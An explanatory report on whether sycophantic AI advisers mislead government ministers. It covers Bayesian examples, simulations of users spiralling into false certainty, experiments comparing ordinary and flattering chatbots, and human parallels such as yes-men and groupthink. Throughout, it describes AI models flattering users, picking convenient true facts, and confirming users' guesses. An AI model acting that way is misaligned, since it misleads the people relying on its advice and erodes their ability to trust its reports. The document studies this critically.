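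A "no" from either adviser lowers the minister's belief that a policy will work to 27 per cent. The honest adviser says "no" to 44 policies, of which 12 work, and the sycophantic one says "no" to 22, of which 6 work. Their "no"s are equally informative because flattery never produces a "no" to a minister who is in favour. A minister with a sycophantic adviser therefore gets half as many warnings, but should take each one just as seriously.

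If the minister treats every answer from the sycophantic adviser as honest, asking will raise her average confidence in the 100 policies to 73 per cent, though only 60 of them work. Flattery half the time is a harsh assumption, and the loss shrinks quickly with less flattery. If the adviser agreed automatically only 10 per cent of the time, a "yes" would justify 81 per cent confidence, not much less than the 86 per cent for an honest adviser.

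### When the conversation continues

A minister who knew exactly how often her adviser flattered her could correct for it and settle on 69 per cent. But she doesn't know the rate, and she will probably consult the model more than once. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) formally modelled this situation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. "Ideal Bayesians" are imaginary people who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

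The simulated user starts out undecided between two claims, one true and one false. In each of 100 rounds she states one of them as her opinion, and is more likely to state the one she currently finds more plausible. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports on one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply is whichever one best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the reply is false. The user then updates her belief. The researchers call a spiral "catastrophic" if she becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

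The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never spiralled into certainty about a false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up sure of the false claim, because the chatbot constantly supported whichever opinion they happened to state first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

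The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they restricted the chatbot to true statements. This made spirals less common but didn't stop them, because the chatbot could still choose the true fact that suited the user. An adviser that retrieves and cites only genuine documents may likewise select the convenient ones. Second, they simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was. These users did better, but when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, the flattery became easier to detect. For these users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection leaves fewer signs of bias.

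The model shows that sycophancy could mislead a careful and rational minister, but not how often it does. Its settings are plausible guesses, and its user learns about the world only from the chatbot, while a minister also has officials, newspapers and an opposition. Real people may also react differently. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, on average, advice from a measurably sycophantic AI model moved people's choices away from their initial leanings.

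### One model in several ministries

Asking whether other ministries agree gives a minister poor protection if they all use the same model. For example, the housing, finance and justice ministries might each be 60 per cent sure that the rent cap will work, and each get a "yes" from the sycophantic adviser described above.

A probability of 60 per cent is odds of 3 to 2. An honest "yes" multiplies the odds by four, because an honest adviser is four times as likely to say "yes" to a policy that works as to one that doesn't. Three honest and independent opinions would raise the odds to 96 to 1, or 99 per cent. A sycophantic "yes" multiplies the odds by only one and a half. If the three answers are copies, only the first multiplies the odds.

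| Answers the ministries receive | Belief if they count every answer as honest and independent | Belief the answers justify |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" from a sycophantic adviser | 86% | 69% |
| Three from separate sycophantic advisers | 99% | 84% |
| Three copies from one sycophantic model | 99% | 69% |
| Three copies from one honest model | 99% | 86% |

The case of the honest model shows that correlated error, in which several advisers make the same mistake because they share a source, can occur without flattery. Real answers are seldom exact copies, because the model's wording is partly random and each ministry may supply different documents. Some of that variation may add information, so the justified level of confidence probably lies between the figures for copies and those for separate advisers.

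The ministries may not realise that they share a model. Three suppliers can sell differently named products that all run on the same model, and officials would have to ask each supplier which model its product uses. The UAE has at least made public that its ministerial council and its Cabinet share one adviser.

If the ministries disagreed about the rent cap, a sycophantic model would tend to support each of them, and its contradictory answers might reveal the sycophancy. Flattery produces a false consensus mainly when the ministries already agree with one another, which is also when a government most needs somebody to object.

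### Political slant

A model that leans towards one side can also produce agreement among ministries that began with different views. This slant can come from the training text, the raters' opinions or the developers' own choices. The orientation tests that placed most commercial models left of centre measure something like this slant, because they give each model the same political statements without telling it what the user thinks.

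Preference training can make a model agree with whoever is using it, or make it favour one political view. Raters who like answers that match the user's view push the model towards agreeing with users on both sides of a question, as Shapira and colleagues point out, and a balanced set of questions will not prevent this. Raters who mostly share one political view could push the model towards that view. Conlon and Schwardmann largely separated the two faults when they compared models. In each of 30 tasks, they sent one message leaning towards each of the two options. A model with a fixed preference for one option would look supportive to one user and critical to the other, so the preference would largely cancel out in the average.

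A minister who agrees with a slanted adviser can't tell slant from sycophancy, because she hears "yes" in both cases, but her opponents can. Suppose another minister thinks the rent cap has only a 40 per cent chance of working, and the adviser tells him that it will work. If the adviser is sycophantic half the time and otherwise honest, its "yes" must be honest, because a sycophantic answer would have been "no". That "yes" should raise his belief to 73 per cent. If the adviser instead favours rent caps half the time regardless of the facts, and is otherwise honest, the same "yes" should raise his belief only to 50 per cent. In that case, he would be wrong to take its disagreement with him as proof that it is independent, since it would often have given the same answer to anyone.

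## Does AI advice harden people's views in experiments?

An ordinary chatbot doesn't seem to harden most people's decisions, at least after one short conversation. In an unusually broad experiment, the chatbot moved people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it favoured the side each person already leaned towards. Other experiments have found that AI can make people surer of themselves or more extreme. Most of these used chatbots that researchers had instructed to agree, and compared them with chatbots that pushed back.

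### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann, both at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited 1,510 American adults online in March 2026. Each person made ten decisions from a set of thirty, 24 of which involved real money. They might split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, estimate a tax bill, or decide how much of $3 to give to a stranger. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not choose tasks to suit a particular result.

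After reading about a task, participants clicked one of two options to show their initial leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice without any AI. For another third, they first talked to a chatbot set up to resemble ordinary consumer products. For the rest, the chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Conversations lasted about three minutes. People were given a ready-made opening message that stated their leaning, and about 86 per cent sent it unchanged.

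The researchers measured the polarisation of choices in each task like this:

polarisation = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

"Up" means the higher end of the scale, such as giving more money. To compare tasks, the researchers expressed the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices normally vary. Without AI, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. Among people who leaned up, the ordinary chatbot lowered choices by 0.11, and among people who leaned down, it raised them by 0.10. This narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. If a standard deviation were 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the gap would shrink from about 26 points to 20.

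The estimates pointed in this direction in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten were even weakly significant. In the one task with a nearly significant effect in the opposite direction, people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Chance could easily produce one such result in 30.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, but in an average conversation only 62 per cent of its arguments did so, and the rest went against the user. A housing minister who favours a rent cap might therefore hear five arguments for it and three against.

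With the extra instruction, the 29-point difference rose to 59 points and the supporting share rose to 77 per cent. Sycophancy clearly influenced people, since it removed most of the conversation's moderating effect, but their choices did not move further apart than without AI. The estimate was −0.03, and its margin of error allows an average polarising effect of at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

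That average combines different results for the two models in the experiment. The older GPT-4o still brought choices closer together when given the extra instruction. With GPT-5.2, the estimate leaned slightly towards polarisation but was not statistically significant. A newer model may follow such an instruction more thoroughly, and a government that told its adviser to be supportive could discover this too late.

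The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between the two groups by 0.12 standard deviations, while the ordinary chatbot did not widen it. People who used the sycophantic version made much the same choices as they would have made alone, but were more convinced that their side was right.

### What experts had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the result. Of these, 84.7 per cent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3 per cent also expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people's choices further apart, and only 10 per cent predicted a moderating effect as large as the real one. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers, as did economists and computer scientists.

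Most of those who predicted moderation thought flattery would backfire, so that more of it would make people doubt themselves more. Only six of the 249 correctly predicted that the chatbot would bring people's choices closer together and that its sycophancy would work against this.

The survey rules out the objection that the researchers chose tasks in which nobody would have feared an echo chamber. It also suggests that experts' warnings about AI echo chambers were based more on how chatbots talk than on evidence of what people do afterwards. But the survey doesn't make the experiment's result more reliable, and its respondents were volunteers from academic mailing lists. The moderating effect was also smaller, at 0.13 standard deviations, on the measure that best matched the survey's wording.

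### How a biased adviser can moderate

The researchers attribute this to the chatbot telling people things they had not considered. People who lean towards an option have usually already thought of some reasons for it, so one new reason against it may influence them more than several familiar reasons in its favour.

One published conversation shows how this might work. A participant had to decide how much of $3 to put into a fund that would grow by a fifth and then be split equally among three people, and leaned towards giving little. The chatbot supported that leaning by calculating that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, but it also pointed out that the group would gain. The participant gave $1.61. In another conversation, the more sycophantic chatbot told someone with the same leaning to trust their instincts, and that person gave nothing. These examples prove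 little by themselves because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two further reasons. Some flattery may make people more willing to listen to an objection, and people may discount praise from a chatbot, as an employer discounts a transcript full of top marks.

Several results fit the idea that people learned something. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The moderating effect was also larger among those who had initially misunderstood a task (0.36, against 0.19 for the others), although that difference could be due to chance. Other explanations fit the results less well. The more sycophantic chatbot moderated choices less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if flattery had backfired. The content of the conversation also mattered, which it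 would not have if people had merely benefited from extra time to think. Random confusion could also bring the two groups closer together, but it would not have made their answers more accurate.

This makes the explanation plausible. But the experiment did not test it directly, because the researchers varied how sycophantic the chatbot was and not how much new information it gave.

They also treat people's greater certainty after a conversation as a sign of learning, which is less convincing. In the 23 tasks without a correct answer, certainty rose by 0.12 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.19 with the more sycophantic one. In the tasks with a correct answer, the sycophantic version seemed to improve accuracy less, but it raised certainty at least as much. A minister may therefore feel well informed after a conversation only because the adviser was agreeable.

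### The task closest to a minister's work

In one of the thirty tasks, participants rated their support for an imaginary bill that would raise every American household's income by $5,000 next year but also cause 10 per cent inflation. A chatbot could help with the arithmetic. For a household that earns and spends $50,000, income and the price of its usual purchases would both rise to $55,000, leaving it no better or worse off. Poorer households would gain and richer ones would lose. Someone who had noticed only the $5,000, or only the inflation, might well change their mind after seeing this.

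The chatbot did not significantly polarise opinions on this bill, but only about 170 people considered it under each of the three conditions, which is too few to detect an effect of average size. The bill was one of eight tasks with a moral or social side, which together provide a larger sample. Another asked how much the government should spend, up to $1 million, to cure a disease that would make 100 people ill for a month. Across the eight tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07.

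So the experiment makes strong polarisation on such questions unlikely, but it doesn't establish that AI moderates opinions about policy. Experts had expected more polarisation in the moral tasks than in any other group. The chatbot instead moderated choices in those tasks, though by less than in the others (0.07 against 0.16), a difference that could be due to chance. The imaginary bill also came from both main parties, which removed the party loyalty that would influence a real minister.

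### Experiments that found harder views

Some early research on chatbots and echo chambers studied people who used chatbots to search for information. According to a summary by Bo and colleagues, people who searched with a language model were more likely than those who used a conventional search engine to ask questions that sought confirmation and to rely too much on wrong results. Later experiments studied how such conversations affect people's beliefs.

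*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines AI advice about quarrels between people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute in which most users of an online forum had blamed the narrator, and then read an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the forum. On a seven-point scale, those who read the supportive answer rated the narrator's behaviour about 2 points more justified and were about 1.4 points less willing to make amends on the narrator's behalf.

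Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were smaller here: those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This may be partly because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person and their point of view. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in a longer version of the paper, published in *Science* in March 2026.

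*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. A brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that users may not notice sycophancy. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann's account of the study, the ordinary versions of the models had no effect on attitudes.

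A rule-finding game produced the most worrying result for ordinary models. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, the AI showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule.

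Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that rise by two" and the AI responds with 8-10-12. The sequence fits both the guess and the real rule, so it cannot reveal the mistake. It may even strengthen the false belief. Someone who updates beliefs correctly multiplies the probability of each possible rule h by the chance that it would produce the example d, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

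p(h given d) ∝ p(d given h) × p(h)

If the numbers go up to 100, there are 125,000 sequences of three even numbers, but only 48 of them rise by two at each step. A random draw is therefore about 2,600 times as likely to give 8-10-12 under the narrow rule as under the real one. A person who thinks the AI drew its example at random will become almost certain of the narrow rule, although the AI chose the example because it fitted their guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that if examples come from each person's own guess, the average beliefs of a large group do not move towards the truth, while individuals become more and more certain.

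In one experiment, 557 people played three rounds of a game in which they tried to find the rule behind number sequences, each with one of five versions of GPT-5.1. Of those whose AI showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent found it with the ordinary version, which had no instructions about how to pick sequences. The ordinary version did no better than a version told to confirm people's guesses, with which 8.4 per cent found the rule, and it raised people's confidence about as much. More people dropped out of the random version than the others, but even if all the dropouts are counted as failures, about a quarter of that group found the rule.

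When an AI was told to contradict their guesses, 14.1 per cent of people found the answer, about half the share who found it when the AI ignored their guesses. An adviser that looks at the evidence independently may therefore be more useful to a minister than one that always objects.

A small experiment by Bo and colleagues shows how a chatbot's agreement can harm practical work. The 24 students had to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and performed significantly worse with a chatbot that agreed with them than with one that corrected them. When their questions contained a misconception, they followed unhelpful advice 47.4 per cent of the time with the agreeable chatbot, against 3 per cent with the other. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and few of these novices noticed which one was flattering them.

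### Why the results differ

The five studies asked different questions, and the table shows what each one compared.

| Study | AI tested | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one | No AI | Choices, accuracy and confidence | Working paper, May 2026 |
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that took the user's side | AI that did not | Belief in being right and willingness to make amends | *Science*, March 2026 |
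| Rathje and colleagues | Chatbots that validated political views | Chatbots that challenged them | Political attitudes and certainty | Preprint, September 2025 |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary, confirming and flattering versions of one model | Versions that contradicted or ignored the guess | Discovery of a rule and confidence | Preprint, February 2026 |
| Bo and colleagues | A chatbot that endorsed misconceptions | A chatbot that corrected them | Beliefs, reliance on advice and performance | Preprint, 2025 |

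Rathje and colleagues' work was apparently still a preprint in November 2026, when *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a paper on how users rate sycophantic AI, cited it as one.

The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the conflict. In Cheng and colleagues' conversations about real quarrels, people rated their own rightness at roughly 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the non-sycophantic one. Nobody knows how they would have rated it without AI. A rating of 5.1 would mean that nearly all of the gap came from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people more self-critical, while 4.3 would mean that nearly all of it came from the sycophantic one making them surer they were right. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of chatbot matters, but not whether an agreeable chatbot is worse than none.

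The studies also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann looked mainly at decisions, most with money at stake, while the other studies looked mostly at beliefs, attitudes or certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot made people more confident without making their choices more extreme. So whether a chatbot appears to harden people's views can depend on whether researchers measure confidence or choices.

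The chatbots' instructions also affected the results. Researchers often exaggerate a fault to make its effects easier to detect, and Bo and colleagues designed one chatbot to support users' mistakes. This shows what effects sycophancy can have, but not how often ordinary products have them. Cheng and colleagues' chatbot is a partial exception, because in the live study it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. In a separate test of 11 models, they found that the AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

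Batista and Griffiths' result is harder to dismiss, because it involves an ordinary model. But the AI in their game could supply only number sequences, so it couldn't point out anything the player had missed, and the players had no other evidence. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot could do a calculation or bring up a drawback. If that explains the difference, a ministry should worry more about an adviser that selects evidence to fit a proposal than about one that praises the minister and then lists the drawbacks. Other results support this. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that one-sided facts did more than validation to make attitudes extreme.

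Results are mixed on whether people want a sycophantic adviser. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the AI more, and Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings are compatible if people like some agreement and ordinary chatbots already provide it. In that case, a minister free to choose an adviser might avoid both one that openly flatters and one that argues.

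### How far the results apply to ministers

None of these five experiments tested ministers or senior officials. The experiments' reassuring results probably apply best to a minister who is new to a question, and least well to one who has defended a policy for years.

Participants in the thirty tasks had only just formed their leanings and could reverse them without anyone noticing. A housing minister, by contrast, may have publicly promised a rent cap in an election campaign. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake. The experiments on personal quarrels and political opinions are closer to that situation, and in both, people became surer after talking to an agreeable chatbot than after talking to a critical one. However, the ordinary models did not shift political attitudes, so a normal chatbot will not necessarily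 harden the views of someone who has publicly committed to them.

A minister who changes course can also lose support in her party, or even her job. She might privately accept a good objection from the AI and still go ahead, so advice would moderate her decisions less than it moderated those of people deciding how much of $3 to give away. The effect on confidence would matter more, because a minister who is surer of the same policy may refuse an amendment or cancel a trial. An experiment that recorded only her choice for or against the cap would show no change.

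A minister's staff make it even harder to compare her with the participants. If AI moderates people by telling them things they had not considered, a well-briefed minister has less to gain, because her officials have already given her the main objections. She would still receive the chatbot's one-sided selection of arguments, but her officials can spot that it is one-sided, which the participants had to do alone. A minister who reads only the top sheet of her briefing is more like the participants, and might benefit more from the neglected third of the chatbot's arguments.

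The greatest uncertainty is about repeated use. The moderating effect was larger among participants who used AI at least weekly (0.26 standard deviations) than among the others (0.10), and it did not fade over the ten tasks. However, frequent users may differ from other people in other ways, and each task covered a new topic, whereas a minister may return to the same policy for months with an adviser that remembers what she said. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, some users became certain of something false over 100 rounds with a sycophantic chatbot. The experiments with real people involved only short conversations, so they can neither confirm nor rule out this effect.

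## Is AI advice more prone to agreement than the human advice ministers already get?

The experiments compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who had no advice or a different chatbot. But a housing minister who doesn't use a chatbot still gets advice from officials, who have their own reasons to agree with her. AI advice could therefore be far from ideal and still be better than what she gets now. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how far chatbots favour their users' side, but nobody seems to have done the same for officials and ministers, so the comparison rests on theory, history and a few related experiments.

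### Why subordinates agree with their bosses

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that a subordinate may have a reason to agree with the boss even if the boss dislikes flattery. In his model, a firm wants a worker to research a question carefully. The manager can't see how hard he works or look up the right answer, so she judges his report by comparing it with what she knows. This is reasonable at first, because a careful report will usually be closer to her own information than a careless one.

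It stops being reasonable once the worker has some idea of what she thinks, because he can then do better by guessing her opinion than by reporting his findings. Suppose the housing minister wants to know how many flats landlords would withdraw from the market after a rent cap. An official's analysis says 30,000, but he has heard that she expects about 10,000. In a simple version of the model, the report that will please her most is:

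report = (1 − w) × his finding + w × what he has heard of her estimate

w = (F + E) / (F + E + H)

F, E and H are the average squared errors in his finding, her estimate and the rumour he has heard about her estimate. The formula assumes that these errors are unrelated and that he knows nothing else. If all three are equal, w is two-thirds and he reports about 16,700. If she has told him her estimate, H is zero, w is 1 and he reports 10,000, the figure she already believed. If he has heard nothing, w falls to zero and he reports 30,000, so judging officials by agreement does no harm when they don't know what view they are expected to agree with.

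Prendergast concludes that stronger rewards make people work harder but also conform more, at the expense of honesty, so a firm may do best without incentive pay. Conformity also tends to move decisions to the top, presumably because reports from below are less useful. This would be an argument for paying civil servants fixed salaries, although a minister can still reward them by promoting them or listening to them.

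Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that the choice is avoidable, because an optimally designed "integrity contract" would make the worker both work hard and tell the truth. That may be right in theory, but a ministry could hardly write such a contract for rewards as informal as a minister's attention. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues from a free-market position that the real problem lies in government, because firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Voters and courts punish governments too, but Block's point still holds in part because they do so more slowly. An official who underestimates the effect of a rent cap may have moved to another department before anyone notices.

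### What carries over to a language model

Preference training resembles Prendergast's firm, because raters who can't easily check a long answer reward the one that looks right to them. A remark such as "I am inclined to go ahead with the cap" then gives the model an opinion to match, as the rumour about the minister's estimate did for the adviser. The remedy is similar too, which is to keep the minister's opinion from the adviser, but this is easier with software. An official who has worked for the minister for two years can't forget her opinions, while a new conversation with no memory and a neutral question may contain no trace of them.

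Unlike an official, a model has no promotion to lose, and the minister can't frighten it. If she shouts at one official for bringing bad news, the others will be more careful next time, but the outburst won't affect a model's next conversation unless a memory system records it. However, an official's career also gives him reasons to disagree, because he may have to defend the figures to a parliamentary committee and a failed policy could damage his reputation.

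Advisers can also slant their advice without any wish to please. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an adviser who wants the same things as the decision-maker, except that he ignores what she would gain by rejecting all his proposals. Suppose an official believes that a building subsidy would help tenants most, but it looks unattractive on paper, so the minister might reject it and do nothing. He may recommend a rent cap instead because it looks better, even if both of them would have preferred the results of the subsidy. Training a model to produce recommendations that users accept might create the same bias, though this extrapolates from a theory about people.

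*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a model of AI advice that contradicts the usual fear of echo chambers. In the model, political distortion does the least harm when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and the most when they diverge. Slanted advice can do little to change the mind of a minister who likes rent caps and already believes they work, but it could remove a useful doubt from one who likes them yet suspects that they reduce the supply of housing. The model also predicts that better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice, so a minister with good officials may also get better advice from AI.

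### Groupthink and multiple advocacy

Advisers also influence one another. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that a close-knit group may come to value unanimity more than testing its plan properly, especially if it is under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who reveals a preference early. One of his main cases was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother told him not to press his objections.

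Janis's theory of groupthink has remained more popular than the evidence for it justifies. He mostly worked backwards from famous disasters, which makes it easy to find signs of excessive agreement. He also compared them with successes, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many of the same advisers handled much better. But later experiments gave mixed results, particularly on his claim that close-knit groups make worse decisions. The organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs in 1998 with newer evidence and gave more weight to Kennedy's political worries. If Kramer was right, a bolder adviser, human or AI, might have raised the missing objection without changing the decision.

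*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) explains how groups can share delusions without friendship or pressure. In its model, people feel hope or dread about the future and can choose how to interpret bad news. If colleagues' denial will make things worse for someone, the truth becomes more painful and that person has more reason to ignore it too, so denial spreads. It limits itself when it benefits others. A language model has no job to lose if the policy fails, so this mechanism gives it no reason to join in, though it may still repeat the group's view if it relies on papers the group wrote.

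The classic remedy for one-sided advice is multiple advocacy, which the political scientist Alexander George proposed in 1972. The leader hears advocates argue for different options before deciding. George thought this worked only if the advocates had comparable influence, information and bargaining skill, and enough time for debate. He also wanted a neutral manager to strengthen the weaker side and bring in missing views. The method is slow, and a leader who has already decided may hold the debate only for show.

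AI could help with George's condition about information. Local councillors often receive hundreds of pages of complex reports only days before a vote and have no independent analysts, according to *Smart Support for Councillors* (2025), an opinion piece from the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank. A councillor who asks a model to find weak points in the council staff's financial forecast is better equipped to argue with the staff. The model cannot supply the influence that George also required, because it has no department or allies to back it.

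### How officials treat advice from machines

Even candid advice from a machine is of little use if people follow it blindly (automation bias) or only when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence).

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts, and whether they accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether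 the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment is more relevant to government because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that Dutch officials had become wary after a recent scandal in which the tax authority, using a risk algorithm, wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. This is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results. In another Dutch experiment from 2023, by Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, police officers trusted and followed a mock policing system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust.

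Those systems gave scores or short recommendations. A language model also writes a fluent explanation, which makes its advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias still occurs with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. A minister who must defend a figure in parliament may therefore check it more carefully than an official who only passes it on.

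Recent experiments do not suggest that people simply ignore AI advice they dislike. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each recorded before and after an AI recommendation. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the recommendations arose.) People who were already nearly certain hardly moved when the AI agreed with them, but moved a good deal when it disagreed. People with intermediate beliefs moved less than nearly certain people did when the AI disagreed with them.

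Someone who knew how accurate the adviser was would react differently from the participants. If the adviser was right 80 per cent of the time, a person who was 95 per cent sure should become about 83 per cent sure when contradicted, a fall of 12 points, while an undecided person should move 30 points after any answer. Participants may have treated a contradiction as a sign that they had missed something important. Their reaction is encouraging for those who want AI to challenge confident ministers, although a belief that a minister has defended in public is probably harder to change than one in a controlled experiment.

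*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) examines what happens when people have two AI advisers, one from their organisation and one of their own. Its 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice and then made a final forecast. When they saw both AI recommendations, they gave their own first judgment only about a third of the weight. The experiment also tested a policy where the organisation's AI shifted its advice to cancel out the error in the personal AI's advice. This reduced the average error but did not remove it. A government that copied the policy would give its officials figures it knew were wrong, and would increase the error for any official who had not consulted a personal AI.

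There still seem to be no experiments in which language models advise serving officials on real policy. The Dutch results are the closest substitute. They give little reason to think that officials are less critical of advice from software than of advice from human experts, but they predate the practice of asking a chatbot to write the whole briefing.

### The Chancellor Trap

Niu is more concerned with who prepares advice than with whether it agrees with the ruler. In the "Chancellor Trap", whoever selects, routes and drafts the papers gains power, though the ruler still signs them. The trap depends on a verification gap between what decision-makers sign and what they can check.

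Besides the Tang eunuchs who controlled the order of the emperor's papers, Niu draws on two other episodes from Chinese history. One is from the third century BC, when the Qin minister Zhao Gao brought a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and he later punished those who had said it was a deer. Niu compares this to training that rewards a model for agreement. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao wanted to find and frighten his opponents, and a model has no fear to exploit. The story better illustrates how badly human advice can fail once dissent becomes dangerous.

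The Ming example is closer to modern government. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. There was too much paperwork for one man, so secretaries came to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved it in red ink. The dynasty's official history says that emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed. A modern minister who receives a polished draft is in a similar position, because she can approve it in a minute but might need an afternoon with the original papers to write a better one.

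The risk of blame widens the gap. An official who wrongly overrides the software has to explain why he ignored an advanced tool, while one who wrongly follows it can point to its good record. Niu therefore expects people to approve drafts they have not really checked, even if nobody ordered them to.

All this could happen with human drafters, and David Davis's complaint about summaries of summaries suggests that it already does. A language model makes drafts cheaper and faster to produce, so the same number of people will have more of them to check. It also changes who gains. A Ming secretary could use his position to pursue his own ambitions, but a model has no career to advance. The power may pass instead to the people who write its instructions and choose its documents, or the government may drift with no one in charge of the drafts.

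### What the panel of ten countries shows

Niu tests one implication of the theory with data from ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration absorbs failures before outsiders notice them, countries should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as their administration becomes more digital. The records come from the AI Incident Database, which relies on public sources such as press reports. Niu measures digital administration with the part of a United Nations index that rates online public services from 0 to 1.

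The main calculation compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend. A rise of 0.1 in the online services score goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability that the database records any incident in that country the following year. With only ten countries, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent margin of error runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1 point. A second method gives a statistically clearer result in the same direction, but it uses only six countries because it has to exclude those with an incident in every year or in none.

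Niu's summary also credits "higher state capacity" in general, which goes beyond these results. The study compared only the online services score with recorded failures. It tested human capital, another part of the UN index, mainly as a predictor of growth in a country's AI workforce. The 80 observations also contain less information than they appear to, because the UN publishes the index only every second year.

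Another problem is that the database includes failures by private companies, such as a self-driving car hitting somebody. A government that improves its tax website can't stop newspapers from reporting those failures. If the panel has found a real pattern, part of it probably has nothing to do with what governments conceal.

The pattern could also be good news. The number of recorded failures depends on how many occur and what share become public. If it falls from ten to five, there may have been half as many failures, or the same number with half the share becoming public. Niu concedes that the data can't distinguish between the two, and offers Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch benefits scandal as examples of long silence that hid serious harm. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often, because digital systems that work well don't become famous cases.

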